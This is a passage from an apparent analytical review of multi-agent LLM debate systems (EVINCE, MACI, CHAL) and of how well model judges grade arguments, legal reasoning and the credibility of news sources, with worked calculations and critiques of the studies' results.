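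The loop also has practical problems. Chang calculates mutual information across a set of cases, so a doctor with a single patient couldn't run the loop as printed. Read literally, the September 2026 version wouldn't run at all. It requires the distance to have changed since the previous round, but before the first exchange the current and stored distances are equal. An implementer would have to skip that test the first time.

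When the rounds end, EVINCE averages the two lists and gives each debater a weight proportional to its CRIT score. Take the bridge debate, with scores of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. If A is 90% sure of the stone bridge and B is 80% sure of the iron one, a plain average gives the stone bridge 55%. The weighted average gives it

(0.4 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.20) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 43%.

The weights have turned a right answer into a wrong one, because B's argument was better supported and A's conclusion was true.

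Earlier versions of the EVINCE paper presented it as a theorem that pairing a confident model with an uncertain one gives the best predictions, but Chang withdrew that claim in the 2026 revision. The mathematics shows only that a mixture's error is never larger than the weighted average of the two models' errors, and the mixture can easily be worse than the better model. For example, if the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, and one model gives exactly those while the other gives 50% and 50%, an equal mixture gives 70% and 30%, which is less accurate than the first model alone. Weighting by score helps if the better-argued list also tends to be more accurate, but EVINCE's two case studies, on diagnosis and news bias, don't test that separately.

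MACI, the system that Chang and Chang published in October 2025, weights debaters by their record over the whole debate. Each has a running grade, which starts at 0.5:

new grade = 0.8 × old grade + 0.2 × average score this round.

A debater's weight is its grade divided by the sum of both debaters' grades. If A's grade is 0.9 in every round and B's is 0.6, A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4.

| | A's grade | B's grade | A's weight | B's weight |
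|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| After three rounds | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| In the limit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The running grade limits the effect of errors in the judge's scores, so a score that is 0.2 too high raises the grade by only 0.04. But because the grade changes slowly and MACI's debates about diagnoses lasted 2.7 rounds on average, the weights stay close to equal. If debater A gives dengue 60% and debater B gives it 36%, with the rest on chikungunya, equal weights give dengue 48%. Weights based on the running grade give it 49% after one round, still 49% after three, and don't bring it above 50% until the seventh. Once the debaters agree on the probabilities, the weights have no effect on the answer.

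### Filtering the arguments

MACI also filters the arguments that debaters read. An argument enters the shared record only if its score passes the 0.30 threshold and its cited passages pass a text-similarity test, whose threshold starts at 0.50. The program discards all other arguments. It gives the debaters the thresholds, but the published procedure has no step that explains a rejection.

Using a score to filter arguments is riskier than using it to weight them. If the judge underrates an argument, weighting still lets the opponent read it and perhaps be convinced, whereas filtering removes it from the debate. The risk grows over time because both thresholds rise when further rounds stop reducing the uncertainty in the combined answer. Chang and Chang intend this to raise standards while consensus forms. It also means a late objection has to meet a higher standard than the arguments that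 produced the consensus.

Contentiousness falls in response to a similar signal. It starts at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on how relevant the evidence is and how far the debaters disagree, and drops by 0.2 when progress stalls. Chang and Chang prove that under certain assumptions disagreement never grows and the debate always ends. The first result holds by construction, since their implementation rejects any update that would increase disagreement. This rule does not make the answer the debaters agree on more likely to be true. As Chang later wrote in the revision of EVINCE, two debaters who share the same wrong probabilities no longer disagree but are just as wrong as before.

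The argument score's role in stopping the debate is less clear. Chang and Chang describe it as one of four signals that must level off, but the main stopping equation leaves it out. An appendix adds a condition that the average score must settle and the judges must roughly agree for two rounds in a row. A noisy judge would keep the scores moving and prolong the debate, which is the opposite of the effect noise would have in SocraSynth.

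The printed dengue example doesn't follow the main rule either. The debaters' disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. The debate then stopped, supposedly because disagreement had levelled off, although it had just fallen by 95%. Stopping was sensible because the debaters barely disagreed by then, but the equation would have required more rounds.

### 1,500 diagnoses

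Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 lists of symptoms covering 30 diseases. The models had no laboratory results or medical histories and had to name the disease in free text. (Self-consistency, in the table below, means sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer.)

| Method | First diagnosis correct | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 6.8 |
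| Majority vote, 20 answers | 73.9% | 92.3 |
| Debate with fixed contentiousness | 74.1% | 22.6 |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 74.7% | 128.6 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 18.4 |

That is 3.9 points better than majority vote and uses a fifth of the tokens. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. An appendix gives the gain over majority vote as 2.9 points, and another table lists the best single model at 73.4%.

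When the models could choose from the 30 diseases, they got 95% to 97% right, so much of the difficulty in the free-text version may lie in giving an answer specific enough to count. In the dengue example, Gemini first answered "viral infection" and then adopted GPT-4o's more specific list. Similarly, in SocraSynth's medical example, Bard, a Google chatbot, first answered jaundice, which is a symptom, and changed its answer to hepatitis in response to GPT-4's arguments. Debate helps with this kind of correction, but requiring the models to name a specific disease might achieve some of it with less computation.

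Chang and Chang also removed parts of MACI one at a time.

| Version | First diagnosis correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.8% | – |
| Equal weights for both debaters | 74.8% | 3.0 |
| Contentiousness held high | 73.9% | 3.9 |
| No filter on evidence relevance | 72.6% | 5.2 |
| Contentiousness held low | 71.8% | 6.0 |

Only the version with equal weights removes a use of the argument score, and the appendix reports a drop of 2.0 points for it instead of 3.0. Even 2.0 is surprisingly large, since the weights it replaces stay so close to equal. Part of the effect could be indirect, because the weighted average also helps determine when the thresholds rise and when the debate ends.

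Chang and Chang report no results for removing only the argument-score filter. They mention a variant without CRIT but don't report how it performed, so it is unknown whether filtering arguments by score helps. The biggest losses came from changing the contentiousness setting and the text-similarity filter, neither of which requires a judge to assess an argument. With contentiousness held low, the debate did no better than the best single model, which suggests that debaters who cooperate from the start add little.

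A second test used 619 news articles about political scandals. The models rated each article's political slant, and the main measure was how far the ratings were from neutral. MACI's average distance was 0.12, against 0.38 for a debate without scheduled contentiousness. This test is less informative than the first because a program that rated every article neutral would have scored a perfect 0.

All these results come from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and may not hold for the models of late 2026. As Chang points out in the revision of EVINCE, a stronger model makes fewer errors that a debate could correct and gives more correct answers that a debate could change to wrong ones.

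A smaller doubt is that Claude may have graded its own arguments. MACI is meant to take its judge from a different model family than the debaters, but its stated rule is to use Claude 3 Opus for pairs that include Gemini. One of the three pairs in the experiment was Claude and Gemini, which Claude would have judged if the rule applied.

### Why scores rise during a debate

In MACI's longest printed example, about a patient with hepatitis C, the average argument score rose from 0.76 in the first round to 0.83, 0.89 and 0.92. The filter could produce such a rise even if the debaters' reasoning did not improve. If five arguments scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in every round, those that passed the filter would average 0.70 with a threshold of 0.3, 0.80 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.90 with a threshold of 0.7. Chang and Chang themselves describe the score as rising while the system filters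 out low-quality arguments.

Falling contentiousness could have the same effect. Late in a debate, the models are prompted to build on what they agree about, and supporting a shared conclusion is easier than attacking another model's.

The diagnoses hardly improved even as the scores did. GPT-4o initially put hepatitis C at 40% and Claude put it at 25%, an average of 32.5%, and by the third round both put it at 35%. In the dengue example, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.87 as Gemini came to agree with GPT-4o, which put dengue at 60% in every round.

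A fairer test would have a new judge score every argument, including the rejected ones, in random order and without the round numbers. If the later arguments still scored higher than those from a debate without the filter, that would suggest the filter had helped improve the reasoning.

### Ruling on every objection

A score can also send an argument back for repair. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, describes a version of MACI that rejects weak arguments or returns them with questions such as "Which premise does the work?". Each debater also has its own contentiousness, which falls when it meets a strong argument:

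new contentiousness = old contentiousness × (1 − β × strength of the incoming argument),

where β controls how readily the debater yields. With β at 0.5, a debater at 0.9 drops to 0.54 after an argument of strength 0.8, and only to about 0.86 after one of strength 0.1. This seems better than SocraSynth's fixed division by 1.2, because a debater no longer becomes agreeable merely because another round has passed. The strength isn't the judge's grade, though. Chang estimates it partly from how consistently the model answers when sampled repeatedly. The paper's experiments don't test the formula in a debate. They mainly test a judge that checks whether a model's answer follows from its own reasoning and orders a retry if it doesn't.

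*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) gives the judge a larger role. It describes CHAL, a system for debating questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each debater sets out its position as a network of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and rates each item's strength from 0 to 1. The debaters then challenge particular items in each other's networks, and a separate model, the adjudicator, rules on every challenge and rebuttal.

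The adjudicator scores both sides for logic, for ethics or for a weighted mix of the two. If the challenger leads by at least a set margin, the critique is valid. If the defender leads by that margin, the rebuttal is valid, and anything closer is unresolved. Each ruling forces a change in the defender's position:

- After a valid critique, the defender must weaken at least one item and record the objection as one it hasn't fully answered.
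- After a valid rebuttal, the item gains 0.02 in strength, up to a total of 0.15 above its original value. The items that support it gain as well.
- After an unresolved exchange, the defender must add an open question to its position.

In one exchange, a debater with a supernaturalist outlook claimed that moral responsibility in human societies implies free will. Its empiricist opponent objected that people also hold corporations and AI systems responsible, even if everything they do is predetermined. The supernaturalist replied that it meant only responsibility in which someone truly deserves blame. The adjudicator gave the empiricist 0.9 for logic and the supernaturalist 0.4, because the original claim contained no such limit. The supernaturalist could then add the limit when it revised its position. This feedback is much more useful to a debater than a falling total because it identifies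 the faulty claim and why it failed.

The network also handles dependence between reasons better than CRIT's average does, because no item can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. An average gave B's case for the iron bridge 0.57 despite the misprinted date, but the network would give it at most 0.09.

However, a debater can raise the overall strength of its position by adding a weaker claim. The overall strength is the average strength of the claims multiplied by n / (n + 1), where n is the number of claims. Three claims of 0.8 give 0.60, and adding a fourth of only 0.7 raises the total to 0.62. CHAL even calculates how much another claim would raise the total and includes the result in the prompt for revisions.

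Giovannelli and Kent tested how much the adjudicator's standards matter. An empiricist and a supernaturalist debated free will from the same opening positions, ten times under each of three standards. Each debate had five rounds and about 50 rulings. Under the ethical standard, which was deontological, the adjudicator judged arguments by universal moral duties. The debater that did better on average in the adjudicator's rulings won.

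| Adjudicator's standard | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Exchanges unresolved | Final strength, empiricist and supernaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% | 0.46 and 0.35 |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 11.8% | 0.49 and 0.37 |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% | 0.52 and 0.52 |

(The wins under ethics alone add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

Giovannelli and Kent conclude that the adjudicator is the main influence on a debate's outcome. Their comparison supports this, since nothing else differed between the conditions. But they overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. When the adjudicator judged on ethics alone, the two positions finished equally strong. It left almost three quarters of the exchanges undecided because most of the arguments raised no ethical point.

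The wins show only which side the adjudicator preferred, because its rulings both steered the debates and decided who won them. One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played both debaters and the adjudicator. The rulings still changed what the debaters argued. Under the logic-only standard, the supernaturalist typically lost its claims about a non-physical soul in the early rounds and turned to empirical evidence, and by the end it was arguing from neuroscience.

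## Can a model tell a sound argument from one that only sounds good?

In the free-will debates, the adjudicator's rulings led the supernaturalist to shift from arguments about the soul to arguments about neuroscience. That was an improvement only if the rulings were right. Researchers check a judge's grades against human ratings, labels that name the flaw in an argument, or correct answers. Human ratings are the usual choice, but they are an inconsistent standard.

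### Rating arguments and speeches

The pairwise comparisons by Ocampo and colleagues separately covered logic, rhetoric and dialectical quality (how far an argument helps to settle a disagreement). The 13,952 pairs came from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The best judge, Meta's open model Llama-70B, matched the human choice on logic for 53.0% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have matched the human choice for 48.3%, because the crowdworkers happened to choose A more often than B.

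The kappa of 0.493 that goes with this result is too flattering. A judge that always gives the same answer should have a kappa of exactly 0, since all its agreement is luck. Ocampo and colleagues report 0.442 for always answering "A" and 0.288 for answering at random, so their figure can't be ordinary kappa. The crowdworkers chose A for about 48% of pairs, B for about 40% and a tie for the rest. If Llama-70B used the three answers in the same proportions, luck alone would produce 41% agreement, and

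kappa = (0.53 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.20.

The rankings look better than the individual choices. When the researchers combined all the comparisons into a ranking of arguments, Llama-70B's ranking for logic correlated with the human one at 0.479, against 0.153 for always answering "A". The judge has evidently picked up something that people value in an argument, but it may not be logic, since the correlations for rhetoric (0.488) and dialectical quality (0.464) were almost the same. Telling the model to consider whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient made hardly any difference. The crowdworkers may be partly responsible, since even the annotators who worked with Wachsmuth and colleagues had trouble separating logic from persuasiveness.

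A speech gives a judge more material to assess, some of which can distract from the argument. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) used 631 opening speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automatic systems, some of which combined arguments by human writers. The researchers gave 23 models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Several models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, exceeded that level of agreement.

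The models ranked the speeches better than they scored them. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave the human debaters about 4 on average. But Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did. With a fixed threshold like MACI's, a gap that large could change which arguments the debaters get to read.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges, each the best of its model family at ranking the old speeches, rated the new ones above those of the human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so the judges may be right. But the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. One judge described the GPT-4.1 speeches in its explanations as the clearest and most coherent, which applies to their form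 at least as much as their reasoning.

The agreement between model judges and people described earlier is weak evidence that models can tell a sound argument from one that only sounds good. A GPT-2 speech is worse than an expert's in both logic and fluency, so a judge could rank the two correctly by fluency alone. That would not work in a debate between current models, where every argument is fluent.

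Experts also struggle to tell fluent arguments apart. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared 180 pairs of model-written legal arguments, each pair arguing the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance. Both experts rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments as the least persuasive, but neither expert put them last. The model judges must have responded to something the experts missed or didn't care about.

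### Naming the fallacy

A fallacy is a pattern of reasoning that persuades people without supporting its conclusion. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who calls a candidate unsuitable because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. They analyse it with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into a claim (the candidate is unsuitable), grounds (the friend's scandals) and a warrant that connects them (a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate). The flaw is in the warrant, which the speaker never states, so a judge has to fill it in before objecting to it. In the bridge debate, A's unstated warrant is that the bridge in the register is the one standing today.

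Models do better at naming fallacies when the task is split into small steps. *Follow My Lead* (2025) turns each fallacy's description into a series of yes-or-no questions, which substantially improved the performance of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A debate judge could answer such questions instead of rating the logic overall.

Test sets for this task tend to be simpler than debates. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) has models extract the logical pattern behind each type of fallacy. It takes all its patterns from a collection named LOGIC because the sentences there are straightforward, and it acknowledges that LOGIC doesn't cover complex fallacies. Naming the fallacy in a sentence is also easier than deciding whether a long argument contains one. A judge that finds fallacies everywhere could do well at naming them and still be useless in a debate. *Truth or Sophistry?*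 (2026) introduces a benchmark, LoFa, for the separate skill of resisting fallacies.

Shi and colleagues built a tutor that teaches people to recognise fallacies, and had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, grade its conversations with students on eight criteria. They report that the grading was at least 80% accurate on each criterion. The criteria are about the tutor's conduct, such as whether it stays on topic, asks for evidence and challenges the student. A judge can assess most of these from the transcript without deciding whether anyone's argument is sound.

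Three annotators labelled 100 conversations and settled their differences, and the researchers then drew 15 positive and 15 negative examples for each criterion. Against those labels, the judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged more than 73%, compared with the 67% a judge would get by calling every conversation positive. The 80% accuracy figure came later, when the researchers inspected the labels themselves because the annotators had found the long conversations difficult. Inspecting them was reasonable, but if such a check concentrates on cases where the judge and the annotators differ, it can only raise the judge's score. With 30 examples, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 61% to 92%.

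The tutor's pilot study is more worrying for anyone who wants criticism from a model. GPT-4o played a teacher who had to show a student that a text was flawed, while the student defended the text. In 53% of conversations, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student.

### Finding the weak point

Many arguments in a debate follow patterns, such as relying on an expert, that are sound in some cases and not in others. Argumentation theorists call these patterns argument schemes. Each scheme has its own critical questions, and the answers determine whether a particular argument is sound.

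*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates this with two arguments against sunscreen. "Dr. Smith says sunscreen is not necessary in May" is an argument from expert opinion, so the questions are whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care, what exactly the doctor said, and whether other experts agree. "I did not use sunscreen yesterday and I was fine" is an argument from analogy, so the questions are whether today's weather is similar to yesterday's and whether the two people have similar skin.

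Debater B's case for 1852 is also an argument from expert opinion, and asking whether other records agree with the date could reveal the misprint. The question "How strong is this argument, from 1 to 10?" doesn't direct the judge to any specific check.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from real debates and online discussions, along with nearly 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. Eleven models each wrote three questions per passage for 34 test passages. Just under 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% from the worst. These figures are probably a little low, because a question counted as useless if it matched none of the labelled questions.

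Many of the models' questions were generic. Half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a similar template but chose better claims to question. Almost any argument contains claims without evidence, so the skill is in finding the one the conclusion depends on.

Models did much worse when they had to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, which is close to what a judge does when it decides whether an objection matters. No model's agreement with people exceeded a kappa of 0.1, and simpler labels, examples and extra training didn't help much. The task is hard for people too, but two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines.

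Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on an easier task, in which it received a list of questions that people had already labelled and only had to find one that asked for the same information as the new question. Its agreement with a person doing the same matching was 0.57. Against complete human labels, which also covered questions with no match on the list, agreement was 0.28, rising to 0.41 with a longer list. So a judge may be quite good at recognising an objection it has been given but poor at working out whether a new one weakens the argument, as it would have to in a live debate, where nobody has written the list in advance.

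The models in this benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. The large difference between matching and judging is still a reason to test the two abilities separately.

### Freedom of expression in Strasbourg

Legal reasoning is a promising test because trained people grade it and a court eventually gives an answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) uses cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks, in four steps, whether the state interfered with the freedom, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

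GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court would find a violation. It worked with three prompts. One gave no guidance on how to reason, one contained an expert's description of the four steps, and one had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, graded 60 assessments of 22 cases. They could consult the court's own reasoning, and they scored each step from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, or 0 if it was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded by the same protocol.

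| | Law students | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on comprehensiveness (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on conciseness (alpha) | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Average comprehensiveness, no guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Average comprehensiveness, expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Average comprehensiveness, official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 |

The judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the students did. But their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score (0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share their own pattern and can't replace human graders.

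The students agreed more closely than their alpha of 0.09 suggests, with comprehensiveness scores within one point of each other 87% of the time. Alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high because nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s. The effect is clearest for the simpler question of whether a step was present at all. The students agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14 because almost every step was present and they would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance.

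The spread of scores also affects the comparison with the judges. The judges marked the lawfulness step as missing in about 18% of GPT-5.4's unguided assessments, while the students marked it as missing in about 10%, and every missing step scores 0. If the judges mostly agreed on those zeros, the wider spread would raise their alpha even if they were no better at grading the steps that were present.

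Low agreement among the students limits what any judge could achieve, because a judge can't predict random differences in their scores. Averaging three graders removes some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average from that of a single grader:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

The square root of this, 0.48, is roughly the highest correlation with the students' average that a perfect judge could expect. Against that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, but Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. The true ceiling may be higher, because a student who was consistently stricter than the others would lower alpha without changing the order of the average scores.

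The judges and the students both ranked the prompt with the expert's steps first and the one with no guidance last. The difference was 0.52 points in the judges' scores and 0.50 in the students'. The judges were therefore useful for comparing prompts over many cases. But they matched the students badly on individual arguments, which are what a debate system needs them to grade.

The judges and the students also disagreed about where the reasoning was weak. The students found the largest problems in the last step, on whether the interference was necessary, but with two of the three prompts the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on legitimate aims. A debater who followed the judges' feedback would have revised the wrong part of its argument.

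*Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, shows what the last step requires. The court accepted the restriction because someone could hide messages in a large pile of printouts, and prison staff couldn't reasonably check every page. Published books don't pose the same problem. Both of the GPT-5.4 assessments that the students read had all the headings but missed this point, which decided the case, and each got a 2 for the step. In one of them, GPT-5.4 also wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, then moved on to the next step as if it were lawful.

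Comprehensive reasoning hardly predicted whether GPT-5.4 agreed with the court. The correlation was 0.08, and the students gave average scores of 4.27 to assessments with correct predictions and 4.20 to those with incorrect ones. The evidence is limited, though, because always predicting a violation would have been about as accurate as GPT-5.4. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, and GPT-5.4 was right 77% of the time with two of the prompts and 82% with the third, so better reasoning had little opportunity to improve the predictions. With only 60 assessments, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3.

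### German exam answers

A model judge did much better in *BenGER*, the benchmark of German law problems. It was tested on 45 solutions to 15 problems. Each problem had one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI assistance, and one by a model. Three human reviewers graded each solution without knowing who wrote it. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and the ten criteria. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and its pass/fail decisions agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.60. Its scores differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest human grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

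Part of the contrast with the Strasbourg study comes from the human grades. The German reviewers' average grade had a reliability of 0.84, which limits a model's expected correlation with it to 0.92.

| | Best correlation with human average | Approximate ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.48 | 69% |
| *BenGER* | 0.76 | 0.92 | 83% |

The German judge still does better, but by much less than the raw correlations suggest. Its task may also have been easier, because the solutions ranged from clear failures to good answers, while the Strasbourg assessments were nearly all fairly good. Arguments in a debate between strong models are probably more like the Strasbourg assessments.

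On the model-written solutions, the correlation fell to 0.64. There were only 15 of these, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the drop could be chance. In a stricter test, the judge can replace one of the five blind reviewers if it agrees with the others about as well as that reviewer does, with some allowance because a model is cheaper. GPT-5.4-mini could replace three of the five reviewers on solutions by people but none on solutions by models, and all five other judges tested also did worse on solutions by models. But each reviewer had graded only about nine model-written solutions, which makes the test hard to pass even for a good judge.

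This matters for debate, where models write all the arguments. It doesn't mean that polished text always persuades the judge, since the leading models often wrote solutions of more than 2,000 words that got at most half marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts.

In *BenGER*, good application of the law and a correct result usually went together, unlike in Strasbourg. But the same judge scored both and had the reference solution, so a wrong result may itself have lowered the score for the reasoning.

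### The debaters' own confidence

Some researchers instead look for signs of good reasoning in the debater. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens it writes have high probabilities, the text was predictable to the model, and researchers often treat this as confidence.

Keramati and colleagues tested whether this confidence correlates with a judge's scores. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated student essays. One, the Constructor, argued for an essay's strengths, and the other, the Auditor, challenged that reading. GPT-5-mini then graded each argument on the rubric that sets the total to 0 after a critical failure. The table gives the correlations. Its last row shows how often the confidence measure would correctly distinguish an argument with a critical failure from one without, where guessing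 gives 0.5.

| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Quality of justification | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Grounding in evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Detecting critical failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

The correlations averaged 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues suggest that support for a position is more predictable than criticism. A good objection is often surprising, so a system that gave more weight to confident arguments would risk undervaluing new objections from the critic.

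The researchers calculated many measures of confidence, such as averages, ranges and slopes over different parts of the text, and each figure here is the strongest correlation for its cell. Some measures would correlate with the scores by chance, so choosing the strongest afterwards exaggerates the relationship.

In a companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), the best predictor of the Constructor's total score was the median over the whole text for one set of essays and the range over the first three tokens for the other. Three tokens are too few to contain any reasoning. Their range might reflect how hard the essay was to discuss, or whether the debater began in the required format. The second explanation would fit the Constructor's highest correlation, which was for following instructions. The two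 papers are not independent evidence, because the correlations in the table are averages of the companion paper's results for the two sets.

The results do not show that either signal tracks sound reasoning. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human grades of the debaters' arguments, and tests on mathematics and factual questions, which have correct answers, are only planned. GPT-5-mini may favor arguments that sound right, giving higher grades to text to which a related model assigns high probability. That would also produce a positive correlation.

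### Questions with no agreed answer

When a question has no agreed answer, there is no standard for showing that a judge favours one conclusion. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people are likely to disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and open scientific problems. They tested five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model answered the questions directly and could reply "debatable" or something similar. It also judged two opposing answers by another copy of itself, either side by side or one at a time, and three-round debates between two copies.

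Models that gave neutral answers were much more likely to take a side when judging. This shift was largest when they compared two answers side by side, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Results were more mixed when the models scored each answer separately, and they often gave opposing answers equal scores if both were well argued. Separate scoring therefore seems safer for such questions, despite the general advantages of comparison.

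A judge can pick a winner on a question that has no answer without being biased, because one side may argue better than the other. Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated and which judged, and found that how often a judge declared a tie depended mainly on the judge. They take this to mean that each judge keeps its own stance whatever the debaters argue. But a stable rate of ties shows only that some judges pick a winner more often than others, not that a judge always favours the same conclusion.

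The examples of the judges' reasons are stronger evidence. In moral dilemmas, the judges often preferred the option that saved more lives. On scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to answer "no". On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent.

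The judge's leaning is hard to spot because each of these reasons is respectable. But the two sides of a moral dilemma disagree about precisely this question of whether to count lives or respect a patient's refusal. If the judge marks a debater down for weak logic because the debater won't count lives, the debater may abandon a position that had no logical fault.

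## Can a model judge whether a source is credible, and does it check the citation?

A judge's trust in a source, like its leaning toward one side of a moral dilemma, can be hard to question because it looks like good reasoning. A judge could justify a high grade by writing "The argument cites an authoritative body", which is a sensible reason, without having checked anything.

How much a judge can check depends on where its information comes from. It may remember the source from training, see only what the debater writes, or have a tool for opening the source.

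| Check | From memory | From the argument alone | By opening the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Only if it is well known | No, apart from obvious slips | Usually |
| Does it contain what the debater claims? | Only if it is well known | Only as far as the debater quotes it | Yes |
| Is it credible on this matter? | Its general reputation | Its tone, and whatever the debater mentions | Its methods and evidence |
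| Is it independent of the other sources? | Rarely | Rarely | If it names its own sources |

A model can't judge the credibility of a county register or a local history of two bridges from memory. It has a better chance with news outlets. Most of the evidence on credibility ratings is about news outlets, because professional raters have already graded thousands of them.

### Rating outlets from memory

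Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only a website's address and asked them to rate its credibility from 0 to 1, or −1 if they lacked information about it. The 2025 version covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its expert ratings combine six lists, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), two organisations that rate news sites.

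On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another's. The correlation between models is more worrying. If two models had only expert opinion in common, and each correlated with it at 0.50, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The models evidently share much that the experts don't, such as similar training text and perhaps similar mistakes.

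So adding more judges helps very little. Averaging the scores of nine models that agree this closely would raise the correlation with the experts from 0.50 to roughly 0.55. It would reach about 0.87 if the models' errors were independent.

Within each company's range, the larger models more often answered that they didn't know a site, while the smaller ones tended to make more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same pattern of refusals and made-up answers, even though they asked only about Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets.

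Refusing to rate a source is better than rating it wrongly, but a debate system needs a way to handle refusals. If it counts "don't know" as a low score, a good local newspaper that the model doesn't recognize will score lower than a mediocre famous one.

### What the ratings rest on

A second large test gave the models homepages to read. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) started with the homepages of English-language outlets and kept the 2,302 with enough text. Six models classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable, and the analysis covers the 2,286 outlets for which all six gave a usable answer.

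The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, with GPT-4o mini wrongly flagging 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These false alarms matter more in a debate than in the study, where almost half the outlets were unreliable. If nine out of ten outlets cited in a debate were reliable, about three quarters of those GPT-4o mini flagged would be reliable.

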